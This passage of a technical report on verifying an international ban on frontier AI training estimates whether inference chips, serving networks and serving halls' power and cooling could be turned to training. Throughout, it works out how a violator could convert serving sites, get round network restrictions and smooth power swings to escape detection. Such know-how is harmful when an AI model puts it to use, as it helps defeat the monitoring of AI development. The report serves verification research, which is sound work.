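A third class of chips gives up memory capacity for speed. In December 2025, Groq, a company that designs inference chips, announced that it had licensed its technology non-exclusively to Nvidia and that its founder would join Nvidia. Nvidia now sells a rack called LPX, with 256 Groq 3 LPUs, to go beside its racks of Rubin GPUs. Each LPU keeps its working data in 500 megabytes of on-chip memory, which it can read at 150 terabytes a second, almost seven times as fast as a Rubin GPU reads its main memory.

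The design that gives LPUs this speed makes them poorly suited to training. An LPX rack has 128 gigabytes of on-chip memory, so the trillion-weight model would fill eight racks for 8-bit serving and 125 for training. Those 125 racks would count as nearly 20,000 H100-equivalents by their 8-bit speed, but they would hold no more training state than 200 actual H100s. Intermediate results would need more memory still, and those for the 8,000-token text in the earlier example would fill the on-chip memory of more than 13 LPUs. A smaller model, with 70 billion weights, fits on one rack for 8-bit serving but needs nine for training.

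The calculation looks less decisive when it includes the rack's slower memory. Nvidia lists 12 terabytes of DDR5, ordinary server memory, in each LPX rack, so two racks could store the full 16 terabytes of training state. Slow memory may be good enough for the optimizer, which uses most of that state only once per step. If each of the 64 trays in the two racks could move 500 gigabytes a second, a figure chosen for illustration, reading and rewriting the state would take about a second. The LPUs would still have to fetch the weights from DDR5 for each pass, and someone would have to write training software for a chip that Nvidia markets only for inference. These obstacles make LPUs a poor choice for training but don't rule it out.

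Nvidia also designed LPX racks to work alongside GPUs. Rubin GPUs process the prompt and compute attention, the part of the model that uses information from earlier text, while the LPUs do much of the remaining work for each new token. A data center that uses LPX racks this way therefore has GPUs that can train models.

### What is reaching data centers in 2026

The Epoch AI counts used above don't break down 2026 shipments by class, but judging by launch dates, general-purpose chips probably make up most of them. Google Cloud still listed the TPU 8t and 8i as "coming soon" in mid-November, although Google may already have been using them internally. Nvidia's LPX was in full production by late August, according to StorageReview, so only a few months of 2026 remained for volume shipments.

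Groq-type chips could become a sizable minority in later years. More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said customers could build installations with up to 25% Groq chips. Huang was describing a possible design, not forecasting sales. Even at that share, the other three-quarters of the chips could still be GPUs.

### Whether specialization would prevent training

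If serving moved to chips that were bad enough at training, a growing serving fleet would add little to a violator's training capacity. Some proposals would require such chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) includes inference-only chips among the tools whose development needs to start early. A chip with little memory of any kind and slow links to its neighbors would be very hard to use for frontier training. But vendors specialize chips to reduce the cost of serving, and most of the changes they make leave the chips able to train.

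Google's previous generation of TPU shows that a chip marketed for inference can also be used for training. Techzine's *Google launches long-awaited Ironwood TPU for AI inferencing* described the chip as built specifically for inference. At the same launch, Anthropic planned to use up to a million TPUs, and its head of compute said the company needed both inference performance and scalable training. SemiAnalysis later wrote that Anthropic's TPUs were mainly for training. Google Cloud now describes Ironwood as a chip for "large-scale training, reasoning, and inference".

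Chips designed for training can also be sold as inference systems. In November 2026, Google announced the TPU 8tx, a system for confidential inference that uses the same silicon as the 8t training chip, according to Tom's Hardware. It has the Boardfly network, and Google also recommends it for small-scale training. Kumari adds in *Google expands 8th Gen Tensor series with agents workload-focused AI chips* that customers can use it to fine-tune models, distill large models into smaller ones and train agents through reinforcement learning. An inspector who cleared a data center because its purchase records listed only inference systems could therefore miss thousands of chips designed for training.

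The growth of reinforcement learning makes it even harder to separate training chips from inference chips. Google sells the 8i for both reinforcement learning and inference, and even LPUs could produce rollouts while GPUs updated the weights. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that regulators may no longer be able to rely on the distinction between training and inference as models use more computation to answer and fine-tuning becomes more powerful.

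A violator could also make up for weaker chips by using more of them. If the 8i achieved only half the 8t's utilization in training, matching 1,000 8t chips would take about 2,500 8i chips, because the 8i also has a lower peak speed. A business would dislike the extra cost and electricity use, but a government that already had the chips might accept both. This reasoning is weaker for LPUs, because they could lose much more efficiency in training, and nobody can calculate the loss from peak speed alone.

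Regulators don't yet have a settled test for telling these cases apart. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists the question of which hardware properties best indicate that a chip is suitable for training or inference as a topic for research. The comparisons here suggest looking at all the memory a chip can reach, how fast it can reach it, its links, and its measured speed in a backward pass. Even a good test would help mainly with new chips, since the millions of general-purpose chips already in data centers would keep their ability to train.

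Another approach, which Scher and Thiergart consider especially promising, is to keep ordinary chips but restrict the links between groups of them. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other and only enough outside bandwidth for text. A group of 128 H100s has 10 terabytes of memory, too little for the common form of the trillion-weight model's training state. But 128 TPU 8i chips have 37 terabytes, so they could train the model on their own. At the 35% utilization assumed above, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over three months.

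## Calculations of the network a training run needs

Separate groups of chips can train one model together only if the network between them can carry the data they have to exchange. The amount of data depends on how the trainer divides the work.

### Four ways to divide the work

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* lists four methods, and large runs combine several of them.

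| Method | What each chip or group gets | What they exchange | Usual path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A full copy of the model and part of the batch | Gradients, once per step | Scale-out network |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every layer | Partial results, several times per layer | Scale-up domain |
| Pipeline parallelism | A few whole layers | Each token's intermediate result, passed to the next group | Scale-out network |
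| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts in each layer | Tokens sent to their experts and back | Either |

Tensor parallelism is the hardest to run over a slow network, because chips can't continue with a layer until the partial results arrive. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, calculates that for most models tensor parallelism becomes inefficient beyond 8 to 16 chips, even over fast links. Data parallelism works better over slow links, because the backward pass produces gradients layer by layer and chips can send one layer's gradients while they compute the next. Pipeline parallelism moves little data, but the later groups of chips sit idle at the start of each step, while they wait for the first results, and again at the end, while the earlier groups finish the backward pass.

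Meta combined these methods to train Llama 3.1-405B. According to *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026), it split each layer across the eight GPUs in a server and divided the layers among 16 servers. Each copy of the model therefore took up 128 GPUs, and 128 copies ran in parallel on about 16,000 GPUs.

### How much traffic the gradients cause

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the traffic needed to train and to serve DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. Its gradients take up 1.34 terabytes in 16-bit form. If each copy of the model sends and receives that much every 10 seconds during training, its traffic is about 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes a second. A group of 72 GPUs serving the same model handles at most about 10,000 tokens per GPU per second. At two bytes per token, the group exchanges about 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes a second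 with the outside. Training therefore needs nearly 200,000 times as much traffic as serving does.

Scher and Thiergart had earlier calculated an even larger gap. For Llama 3.1-405B, with a step of 6.2 seconds, they put gradient traffic at 131 gigabytes a second in each direction for a group of 128 GPUs. Serving text on the same group would take 85 kilobytes a second.

These ratios are so large mainly because serving needs so little traffic. The training figure is modest compared with the ports on AI hardware:

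$$\text{traffic per GPU, each way} = \frac{\text{bytes of gradients}}{\text{GPUs per copy} \times \text{step time}}$$

With 72 GPUs per copy and a 10-second step, this gives 1.9 gigabytes, or 15 gigabits, a second per GPU in each direction (30 gigabits counting both directions). Nvidia's GB200 rack, which joins 72 GPUs into one scale-up domain, has 3.6 terabytes a second of outside bandwidth, or 400 gigabits a second per GPU. Servers with eight H100s also typically have a 400-gigabit port for each GPU. The gradient traffic would use about 4% of that capacity, or 8% if the copies exchange gradients around a ring, which doubles the traffic.

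One GB200 rack could hold a whole copy of this model. The training state takes up 10.7 terabytes at 16 bytes per weight, and the rack's 72 GPUs, with 192 gigabytes of memory each, have 13.8 terabytes in total.

### Batch size, step length and overlap

The 10-second step is a round number, and the real length depends on how many tokens are in a batch and how fast the chips process them. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's training run on 2,048 H800s took 19.9 seconds per step, and the run's throughput implies 63 million tokens per batch. DeepSeek-V3 has the same architecture and number of weights as R1.

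GB200 racks would be faster. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) measured 1,048 trillion operations a second per GPU when training DeepSeek-V3 on 256 of these GPUs. Zhao and colleagues give 250 billion operations per token, so a rack would process about 300,000 tokens a second. The table assumes the same batch of 63 million tokens, one copy of the model on each rack and a ring exchange.

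| Racks | GPUs | Step time | Traffic per GPU, each way | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1,512 | 10 s | 30 Gb/s | 7 days |
| 100 | 7,200 | 2.1 s | about 140 Gb/s | 37 hours |
| 500 | 36,000 | 0.4 s | about 700 Gb/s | 7 hours |

Adding racks shortens each training step but leaves the gradients the same size, so each GPU has to send them more often. At 500 racks, the traffic exceeds what a 400-gigabit port can carry. The trainer could then spread each copy of the model over two racks, which would halve the traffic per GPU, or use a bigger batch. But bigger batches eventually bring less improvement per token, as *Mixture-of-Kittens* (2026), a study of training software for these racks, also notes.

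Mixture-of-experts models like DeepSeek's need more network capacity than ordinary models for the same amount of arithmetic. Each token uses only 37 billion of the 671 billion weights, but the copies of the model must exchange gradients for all of them. An ordinary model with 37 billion weights would do a similar amount of arithmetic with about an eighteenth of the gradient traffic.

Sending gradients while the backward pass is still running hides much of the delay from a slow network. The backward pass takes about two-thirds of the computing time, so a 10-second step leaves about 6.7 seconds for the exchange. The next table applies this to the 21-rack example with less bandwidth outside each rack.

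| Bandwidth per GPU | Exchange time | Step without overlap | Step with overlap | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP with overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s | 0.7 s | 10.7 s | 10 s | 7 days |
| 40 Gb/s | 7.5 s | 17.5 s | 10.8 s | 8 days |
| 4 Gb/s | 75 s | 85 s | 78 s | 8 weeks |

Cutting the network to a tenth of its normal speed would therefore delay this violator by less than a day. Even at a hundredth of normal speed, the run would finish in two months, and low-communication training could shorten that. The network between Google's older TPU v5p pods was similarly slow, at about 50 gigabits a second per chip, but How To Scale Your Model calls training across several pods "fairly straightforward" if each pod processes at least 71,000 tokens per step.

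The calculation covers pre-training and other training that updates all the weights. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that reinforcement learning may need much less traffic, because most of its computation is rollouts. If each serving rack received a fresh 8-bit copy of the weights every ten minutes, an interval chosen for illustration, the transfers would take only about 0.12 gigabits a second per GPU. The chips that compute the gradients would still need a training network, but there could be far fewer of these chips.

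### Experts on eight-GPU servers

In the rack example, only the gradients leave the rack. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, so a copy of the same model needs at least 17 servers to hold its training state. Traffic between those servers then has to cross the scale-out network along with the gradients.

DeepSeek trained V3 this way. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a pipeline with 16 stages, with the experts for each stage spread over 64 GPUs in eight servers. In every layer that uses experts, each token's 7,168 numbers travel to their experts in 8-bit form and return in 16-bit form. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on four servers. Over 58 such layers, and with the same traffic again in the backward pass, this comes to about 10 megabytes per token:

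$$7{,}168 \times (1+2) \times 4 \times 58 \times 2 \approx 10^7 \text{ bytes}$$

If a step processes 63 million tokens in 19.9 seconds, each of the 2,048 GPUs sends about 120 gigabits a second on average. The actual figure is slightly lower because some tokens go to an expert on their own server. The gradients add only a few gigabits a second, since this layout has two copies of each expert. An inspector who calculated only the gradient traffic would badly underestimate the network this layout needs. Without the four-server limit, and with 16-bit numbers in both directions, *expert parallelism*, a technical note on the method, gives 108 gigabytes of traffic for every 4,096 tokens, or about 26 megabytes per token.

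DeepSeek's network could carry the training traffic. Zhao and colleagues measured more than 40 gigabytes a second per GPU in tests of expert traffic, close to the limit of a 400-gigabit port. According to the technical report, both the expert and the pipeline traffic can move entirely during computation.

A violator with a slower network could instead arrange 31 servers in a pipeline, with each server holding two complete layers and all their experts. The training state would fill a little over half of each server's memory. Within the pipeline, only intermediate results would pass between servers, at 14 kilobytes per token in each direction. At the speed that the Megatron Core study measured on H100s, 368 trillion operations a second, this would take about 10 gigabits a second per GPU. Running eight such pipelines, with nearly 2,000 GPUs in total, would add about 4 gigabits a second per GPU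 for gradients. Each server would then need roughly 120 gigabits a second, compared with nearly 1,000 in DeepSeek's layout. The GPUs would be idle for about 11% of each step while the pipelines filled and emptied.

This result is calculated and has not been tested in a training run. Uneven use of the experts, bursts of traffic and software problems could all make a real run slower. The calculation still shows that an inspector can't work out the minimum network for training from how companies train today, because they design their runs for the fast networks they have.

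### How serving sites are wired

The serving figure of 1.4 megabytes a second assumes that a group of 72 GPUs handles each request from start to finish. Many large services now use one pool of GPUs to process the prompt and another to generate the answer. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) calls this split the standard approach for large-scale serving. Prompt processing needs a lot of arithmetic, while the speed of generation depends mostly on memory bandwidth, so operators can tune each pool for its task.

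The first pool must send the second its cache of intermediate results for the prompt, which is far larger than the prompt's text. Zhao and colleagues give 70 kilobytes per token for DeepSeek-V3 and 516 kilobytes for Llama 3.1-405B, compared with two bytes per token in the text-only calculation. A 72-GPU group that only processed DeepSeek prompts, at 10,000 tokens per GPU per second, would send out 51 gigabytes a second, or 5.6 gigabits a second per GPU. That is over a third of the 15 gigabits a second that training the model would need in the first example.

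Published figures suggest that real services reach this level. *Prefill-as-a-Service* found that eight H200s processing 32,000-token prompts for another model, MiniMax-M2.5, produced about 60 gigabits of cache per second, or 7.5 gigabits per GPU. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) analyzed a week of records from an application at Alibaba. In a typical hour, sending the cache took about as long as processing the prompt. An operator whose transfers take that long has a commercial reason to buy a faster network.

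Expert parallelism creates a second need for fast links. *ExpertPlex* (2026) cites a DeepSeek-V3 serving unit with 32 GPUs for prompts and 320 for generation. To generate each new token, the 320 GPUs exchange data in every layer, so delays add up. In an idealized calculation, Zhao and colleagues find that 400-gigabit ports would limit DeepSeek-V3 to 67 tokens a second for each user, assuming the network is always busy. A serving cluster like this has the same kind of ports as the cluster that trained the model.

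Newer designs may increase the traffic between pools again. *Should You Split Decode?* (2026) examines systems that also separate attention from the experts during generation. In these systems, data cross between the two pools twice per expert layer for each new token.

Larger scale-up domains have the opposite effect, because they keep the expert traffic inside a rack. Zhao and colleagues calculate that moving from 400-gigabit ports to the links inside a GB200 rack would cut the time for each exchange from 121 microseconds to 7. NVIDIA promotes the rack for this use and says it lowers the cost of serving very large models. An operator whose model fits in one rack could save money by buying less bandwidth between racks. But training would also need less of that bandwidth, since each rack could hold a whole copy of the model, including its experts.

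StorageReview describes Virgo, Google's 2026 scale-out network, as a single fabric for both its training chip, the TPU 8t, and its serving chip, the TPU 8i. Virgo's stated capacity works out to about 350 gigabits a second for each of 134,000 training chips. If serving pods get even a tenth of that per chip, a violator could combine many pods into one training run.

Small sites have less reason to buy a fast network. *RAPID-Serve* (2026) notes that processing prompts and generating answers on separate GPUs assumes a fair-sized cluster with fast links, and can be counterproductive on one or a few servers. A site near users that runs a smaller model can put a full copy on each server. The servers then exchange little except requests, answers and occasional new weights, so ordinary Ethernet can connect them. Sarbakysh and Moskvin rented Azure machines of this kind for their experiments, with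 two older GPUs per server and one 100-gigabit Ethernet link between the servers.

Even that link provides 50 gigabits a second per GPU, more than the rack example needs for gradients. On an eight-GPU server, the same link would provide 12.5 per GPU, slightly less than the 31-server pipeline needs. The number of GPUs at the site is a bigger obstacle, because links between cities are usually much slower than those within a building. A hundred small sites can't easily act as one cluster without low-communication training.

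### What a site without a fast network would need

A large site with slow Ethernet could install a training network. Zhao and colleagues count the parts needed for a standard two-layer design with 2,048 ports, one for each GPU. The first layer of switches connects to the servers, and the second connects the first-layer switches to each other. The table compares this full refit of 256 eight-GPU servers with a cheaper one that gives each server a single 400-gigabit port. The quantities for the cheaper refit follow from the same design.

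| Equipment | Port for every GPU | Port for every server |
|---|---|---|
| 400-gigabit network cards | 2,048 | 256 |
| 64-port switches | 96 | 12 |
| Cables from servers to switches | 2,048 | 256 |
| Cables between switches | 2,048 | 256 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate that the full network would cost $9 million, which would hardly deter a state. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 15 days on 2,048 H100s at the speed used above. The cheaper network provides 50 gigabits a second per GPU, which is less than half of what DeepSeek's layout needs but over three times what the 31-server pipeline needs.

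The type of cable depends on distance. Hot Chips' *AI Rack Tutorial* (2025) gives a reach of less than 5 meters for active electrical cables, enough for a switch in the same rack or the next one. Optical cables reach 30 to 50 meters, and separate optical transceivers, one at each end of a fiber, can cover a kilometer or more. If every link between switches used transceivers, the full refit would need 4,096 of them and the cheaper one would need 512. The servers must also have free slots for the cards, and the switches need rack space, power and cooling.

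If we assume that a technician can fit the cards in four servers a day, or lay and test 50 cables, the full refit would take about 146 days of labor, or just over a week for 20 technicians. The cheaper refit would take the same team four or five days at most, mainly to open the 256 servers. Finding faulty links and tuning the software could add weeks. A site eight times as large would need eight times as many parts and technicians to finish in the same time.

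Delivery could take longer than installation. Delivery time depends on vendors' stocks of switches, cards and transceivers when the order arrives, so the time one refit takes isn't a reliable estimate for another. A violator could avoid the wait by ordering early and storing the parts, though the purchases might attract attention. It could also reuse the network equipment from a training cluster that the ban had left idle.

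Some sites may not need a refit. Each server in DeepSeek's cluster had a ninth network card, also running at 400 gigabits per second, dedicated to storage. A serving operator can use a similar link to load 671 gigabytes of weights in about 13 seconds. If the switches behind those cards can carry traffic between all the servers at once, the storage network already provides as much bandwidth as the cheaper refit.

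## Measurements of power and cooling in serving and training halls

A site with enough chips and a fast enough network may still lack the electricity or cooling to train at full speed. Training works the chips harder than serving does and keeps them busy for weeks, so how fast a site can train depends largely on which of the two jobs the operator planned the building for.

### From the grid to the chip

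A data center takes electricity from the grid at high or medium voltage, and transformers lower the voltage. Switchboards split the supply among the halls, panels split it again among the racks, and power supplies in each rack convert it for the chips. During an outage, a backup supply, usually batteries, provides power until generators start. Every stage has a maximum load, and a breaker cuts the current if the load stays above that maximum for too long.

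*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes this chain at a 150 MW Meta site with about 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips.

| Stage | Number at the site | Capacity of each |
|---|---|---|
| Building | 5 | About 30 MW |
| Main switchboard | 60 | About 3 MW (2.7 for computing, 0.3 for cooling) |
| Power panel | Not published | 197.5 kW |
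| Rack of 36 chips | About 2,300 | 49.2 kW planned, 72 kW if every part peaked at once |
| Chip | About 83,000 | 1,200 W maximum, 960 W planned |

Some of these limits have slack. Meta used to plan for 2.5 MW of computing per switchboard, which gives the site its 150 MW. Planning for 2.7 MW instead added 8%. Breakers also tolerate short overloads. A main switchboard can carry a 20% overload for about 45 seconds, and a panel can carry a 10% overload for 17 minutes but trips within a minute at 40%. Chips exceed their ratings for far shorter periods. *Minos* (Jain, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open hardware standard that lets a 700-watt chip draw twice its rating for up to 20 microseconds.

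The grid connection is much harder to expand. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual time to build a data center at 18 to 36 months and the time for the grid work at 5 to 10 years. The wait ranges from two years in Mumbai and two and a half in Dallas to seven in Virginia and ten in Amsterdam and Tokyo. Lead times for large transformers roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024. A violator who wants a model within months is therefore limited to the power supply the site already has.

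### What serving and training draw

The best-known comparison of power use in training and serving comes from Patel and colleagues at Microsoft, who published it in 2023 and 2024. They measured the headroom in both kinds of cluster, which is the gap between the most power a cluster drew and the most its operator had to allow for. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) gives the headroom as about 3% in training and 21% in serving.

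Individual servers draw a lot of power in both serving and training, so the difference between the two kinds of hall comes from timing. Serving chips draw the most power when they process prompts, which happens at different moments on different servers, while training chips all peak together.

A serving cluster that peaks at 79% of its power allowance leaves room for about 27% more servers on the same supply. Patel and colleagues built a system called POLCA that lets the operator use this room. The operator installs about 30% more servers, and POLCA slows some of them down on the rare occasions when total power use gets too close to the limit. This practice, called power oversubscription, is useful because power is scarce. *Lit Silicon* (2025) also reports that operators have plenty of room for oversubscription in serving and less in training, which uses nearly all of its allotted power.

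Later work has reduced the power used for serving further. *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) tests separate power controls for the chips that process prompts and the chips that generate answers. The controls cut a server's average draw by 22.6%, enough to fit about 29% more serving capacity into the same power budget. A hall that uses such savings to add chips will have a larger power shortfall if it switches to training, because it can't run them all at full draw.

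The 21% figure may be out of date. A pool of chips that only processes prompts probably draws power much as a training cluster does, and a service short of chips has fewer quiet hours. The training figure is also uncertain. Vercellino and colleagues cite a separate test by Latif and colleagues in which a server with eight H100s peaked at 8.4 kW during training, 18% below its 10.2 kW rating. That test used small models on single servers, which may not have worked the chips as hard as a frontier run would.

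Some operators give their halls enough power for either serving or training. Meta's cluster can do both, so its engineers planned its power for pre-training, which they consider the most demanding use. A hall like that could switch from serving to training without exceeding its design power. An inspector would need to know which use the operator planned each hall's power for, and chip inventories don't record that.

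### Power for the 100,000-chip site

Epoch AI puts the IT power of a GB200 at 2,090 watts, compared with 1,453 for an H100. A GB200 counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents. The example site of 100,000 H100-equivalents therefore needs 145 MW if it consists of H100s, but only 83 MW if it consists of 39,500 GB200s. (A site with 100,000 actual GB200s would need 209 MW.)

Meta's planning figures support the GB200 estimate. Its engineers calculated that about 74,000 of these chips would fit at the site if each could draw its full 1,200 watts. That is 2,000 to 2,200 watts of supply per chip, depending on whether one counts the extra 8% that was planned.

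Cooling and other overhead add to these figures. If computing takes 90% of a site's electricity, as in Meta's switchboard budget, the totals are 161 MW for the H100s and 92 MW for the GB200s. An operator who had oversubscribed by 30% would have only about 112 MW of IT power available for the H100s or 64 MW for the GB200s.

### A hall with more equipment than power

Suppose a serving hall has 100 MW of supply and equipment that would draw 130 MW at full load. For training, the operator could run 77% of the chips at full power and switch off the rest, or run more of them under a power cap, which limits how much each chip may draw.

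Reducing a chip's power lowers its speed by a smaller percentage, at least at first. Using Meta's simulations of its own workloads, Ardestani and colleagues project that cutting a GB200 from 1,200 to 1,000 watts slows pre-training by 5%, and that cutting it to 900 watts slows it by 12%. When Meta later raised its actual cap from 960 to 1,020 watts, it reported a gain of 2 to 3%. This is slightly less than the projections imply, so caps may slow training a little less than projected.

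Capping each chip at 900 watts, 75% of its maximum, would not bring the whole hall down to the 77% that the supply allows, because the cap doesn't reduce the power that network cards, processors and switches need. The operator would have to cut about 480 watts from each chip, to about 720. Meta's rack budgets lead to nearly the same number. Meta's projections stop at 900 watts, but speed was already falling faster there, and in the company's tests memory also slowed by 15% between 1,000 and 800 watts. If the decline simply continued at the last rate, chips at 720 watts would lose a quarter of their speed.

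The table compares the options for a run that would take 33 days with every chip drawing full power, as the 10²⁶ FLOP run would at the example site.

| Cap per chip | Share of chips running | Speed of each | Total speed | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (1,200 W) | 77% | 100% | 77% | 43 days |
| 1,000 W | 85% | 95% | 81% | 41 days |
| 900 W | 90% | 88% | 79% | 42 days |
| About 720 W | 100% | 75% at most | 75% at most | 44 days or more |

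The best choice is a mild cap with 15% of the chips switched off, but the four options differ little. A violator in this hall would lose roughly a fifth of its training speed whichever it chose. Other chips will have different curves.

The loss is smaller if the 130 MW is the sum of the servers' labeled power ratings. If servers peak 18% below their ratings, as in the test by Latif and colleagues, the hall would draw 107 MW. A mild power cap on all the chips would then close the gap and slow the run by less than 5%.

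Training also makes it harder to use the supply evenly. Each chip has to wait for the slowest one, so a cap on a few racks slows the whole job. At Meta's site, the switchboards had 160 kW to spare on average, but 13% of them had less than 50 kW. The switchboards with the least to spare limited the cap for all the racks, which left 5 to 10% of the power unused. Moving computing racks to even out the load would have meant re-laying a lot of fiber.

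Meta recovered some of this with software called Dimmer. It reads the load on each switchboard and panel every second, averages the readings over seven seconds, and lowers the power caps on the chips downstream when the load reaches 97% of the limit. Dimmer increased the cluster's throughput by about 2%.

A violator would have to set its power caps before the run starts. Based on Meta's figures, a main switchboard at 30% overload would probably trip after 30 to 45 seconds. POLCA allows 40 seconds for a cap to take effect, so an emergency cap might come too late. Newer chips accept caps much faster.

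### What the swings do

Power draw also rises and falls within each training step. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports the draw of racks of H100s during a large training job. The chips drew close to their maximum while computing and fell close to idle while exchanging data, and most of the variation was at frequencies between 0.2 and 3 Hz. The frequency depends on the job, and in some jobs the dips come tens of seconds apart. Exchanging gradients during the backward pass shortens the dips, but most jobs still pause at the end of a step.

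Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, used earlier measurements of this kind to model the load. In their model, each cycle lasts about a second. The computing phase takes up 55 to 80% of the cycle, and power drops by an average of 30% for the rest. At the example site, a 30% drop would be 44 MW for the H100s and 25 MW for the GB200s. If every H100 fell from 700 watts to 170, the idle draw that Jain and colleagues give for a comparable AMD chip, the drop would be 53 MW.

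Power systems have natural frequencies, and small changes in load that repeat at those frequencies can build into large oscillations. Choukse and colleagues give three ranges. Below 1 hertz (one cycle a second), whole regions of a grid can oscillate against each other. Between 1 and 2.5 hertz, neighboring generating units can do the same. From about 7 hertz upward, the long shafts of turbines can twist until the metal weakens or breaks. Most of the power variation they recorded overlaps with the two lower ranges. Shaft damage is a less direct risk because it would take faster components of the swings or a different kind of job.

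Large disturbances of this sort have already happened without AI. In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida set off oscillations across the eastern US grid that ended only when operators took the plant out of service. The plant's own power swings were about 200 MW, four or five times those of the H100 site.

Ko and Zhu added seven 1 GW training data centers to a simulation of the western North American grid, where they made up 11.5% of the load, and let a fifth of each center's power fluctuate. The grid's frequency, normally a steady 60 hertz, swung by up to 0.2 hertz. When they halved the grid's inertia (the resistance to change that heavy spinning generators provide), it swung by more than 0.4 hertz. Concentrating the same load in three larger sites also made the swings larger.

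These results depend heavily on the frequency of the training load's swings, which happened to match an unstable oscillation of about one cycle a second that the model grid had before the data centers were added. When Ko and Zhu replaced seven generators with renewable sources, inertia fell further, but that oscillation disappeared and the swings became smaller than in the original case. A single 145 MW site would probably have little effect on a large grid. It could matter more on a weak local line, or if the site runs on its own generators with no other customers to dilute the swings.

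Starting and stopping a run can also cause trouble. NVIDIA notes that power plants can take from one to 90 minutes to follow a sudden rise in demand. Some grid operators therefore limit how fast a large customer may change its draw. Song and colleagues give limits of 10 MW a minute in Alberta and 60 MW a minute in Denmark. A site going from half load to 145 MW would need about seven minutes in Alberta and just over one in Denmark, a negligible delay for a run that lasts weeks.

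A crash in a training run is harder to control because thousands of chips can go idle at once, leaving the grid with more power than it can use. In 2024, 1.5 GW of data center load in Virginia disappeared within 82 seconds after a fault on a power line. Training didn't cause that event, but it shows how quickly data center load can fall.

Power swings don't stop the chips from training, but other people notice them, which is the main problem for a violator. A utility could fine the site or disconnect it, although in an overt conversion a state could order the utility to tolerate the swings. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes using the rhythm of the swings as evidence of hidden training.

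### Smoothing the swings

Operators have several ways to flatten the load, and they differ most in what someone has to install.

The quickest way to remove the pulses in power draw is filler work, useless calculations that keep the chips busy while they wait for data. Choukse and colleagues built a version called Firefly, which slowed training by less than 5% but needed many processor cores to monitor the chips' activity every millisecond. Meta's version runs all the time and reduces its activity when it detects that the real job needs the chip. It can draw nearly 800 watts per chip, and on a training cluster covering the whole site it removed the pulses while reducing speed by less than 3%. An engineer can switch it on with a single software setting.

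GB200 chips have built-in power smoothing. The operator sets how fast the chip's power may rise and fall, a floor below which it may not drop, and how long it stays at the floor after work stops. Choukse and colleagues tested the feature on real chips with an artificial load, then simulated it on their recorded training job. With the floor at its highest setting, 90% of the chip's power rating, the simulated job used 10.5% more energy.

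Power draw still varies somewhat, because the chips can briefly exceed their rating by 10%. The remaining range is about 20% of the rating, or about 9.5 MW for the 39,500 GB200s at the example site. A utility that allowed swings of 10 MW would accept this, but a stricter one would require further measures.

Energy storage wastes less power because it charges during dips and discharges during peaks. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), storage inside a rack covers milliseconds to seconds, while batteries for the whole site cover minutes, but rack storage also adds new ways for a rack to fail.

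| Remedy | Cost to the run | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Filler work | Less than 3 to 5% of speed | Write or obtain the software, then change a setting |
| Smoothing in the chip | Up to about 10% more energy | Change settings (GB200 and later Nvidia chips) |
| Storage in each rack | Little | Buy the units and fit them to every rack |
| Batteries for the site | Little | Build and connect a battery plant |

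Choukse and colleagues describe the software as quick to deploy but give no installation times. For rack storage, the number of racks gives a rough idea of how long installation would take. The GB200 site would have about 1,100 racks of Meta's type, and the H100 site about 6,250 racks with 16 chips each. If, for illustration, one team could fit storage to four racks a day, 20 teams would need two weeks for the GB200 site and eleven for the H100 site, plus the wait for delivery. Building a battery plant for the whole site would probably take months.

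A violator in a hurry would therefore use settings and software, and accept the waste. Filler work fits within the same power supply because it raises the average draw without raising the peak. But the extra electricity becomes heat that the cooling has to remove.

### Cooling

Nearly all the electricity that a rack draws ends up as heat. The flow of air or water needed to carry it away is

$$\text{flow} = \frac{\text{heat}}{\text{density} \times \text{specific heat} \times \text{temperature rise}}$$

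where specific heat is the energy that warms one kilogram by one degree. The next table assumes that air warms by 15°C on its way through the rack and water by 10°C. The largest rack is Nvidia's own design with 72 GB200s. Its power of 132 kW follows from Epoch AI's figure of 1,833 watts per chip for the server alone, and *EasyRider* (2026), a study of power swings in training, cites 120 kW.

| Rack | Heat | Air needed | Water needed |
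|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 17.7 kW | 1 cubic meter a second | 0.4 liters a second |
| 36 GB200s (Meta) | 49.6 kW | 2.7 cubic meters a second | 1.2 liters a second |
| 72 GB200s (Nvidia) | 132 kW | 7.3 cubic meters a second | 3.2 liters a second |

If the front of a rack measures 1.2 square meters, air would have to blow through the largest rack at about 6 meters a second, and faster where equipment blocks the way. The fans would use a great deal of power, and the hottest chips would still be hard to cool because so much heat comes from so small an area. Jain and colleagues note that the maximum power of a single GPU has risen from 300 watts to over 1,400 in four generations. Liquid cooling solves these problems by pumping coolant through metal plates that sit directly on the chips.

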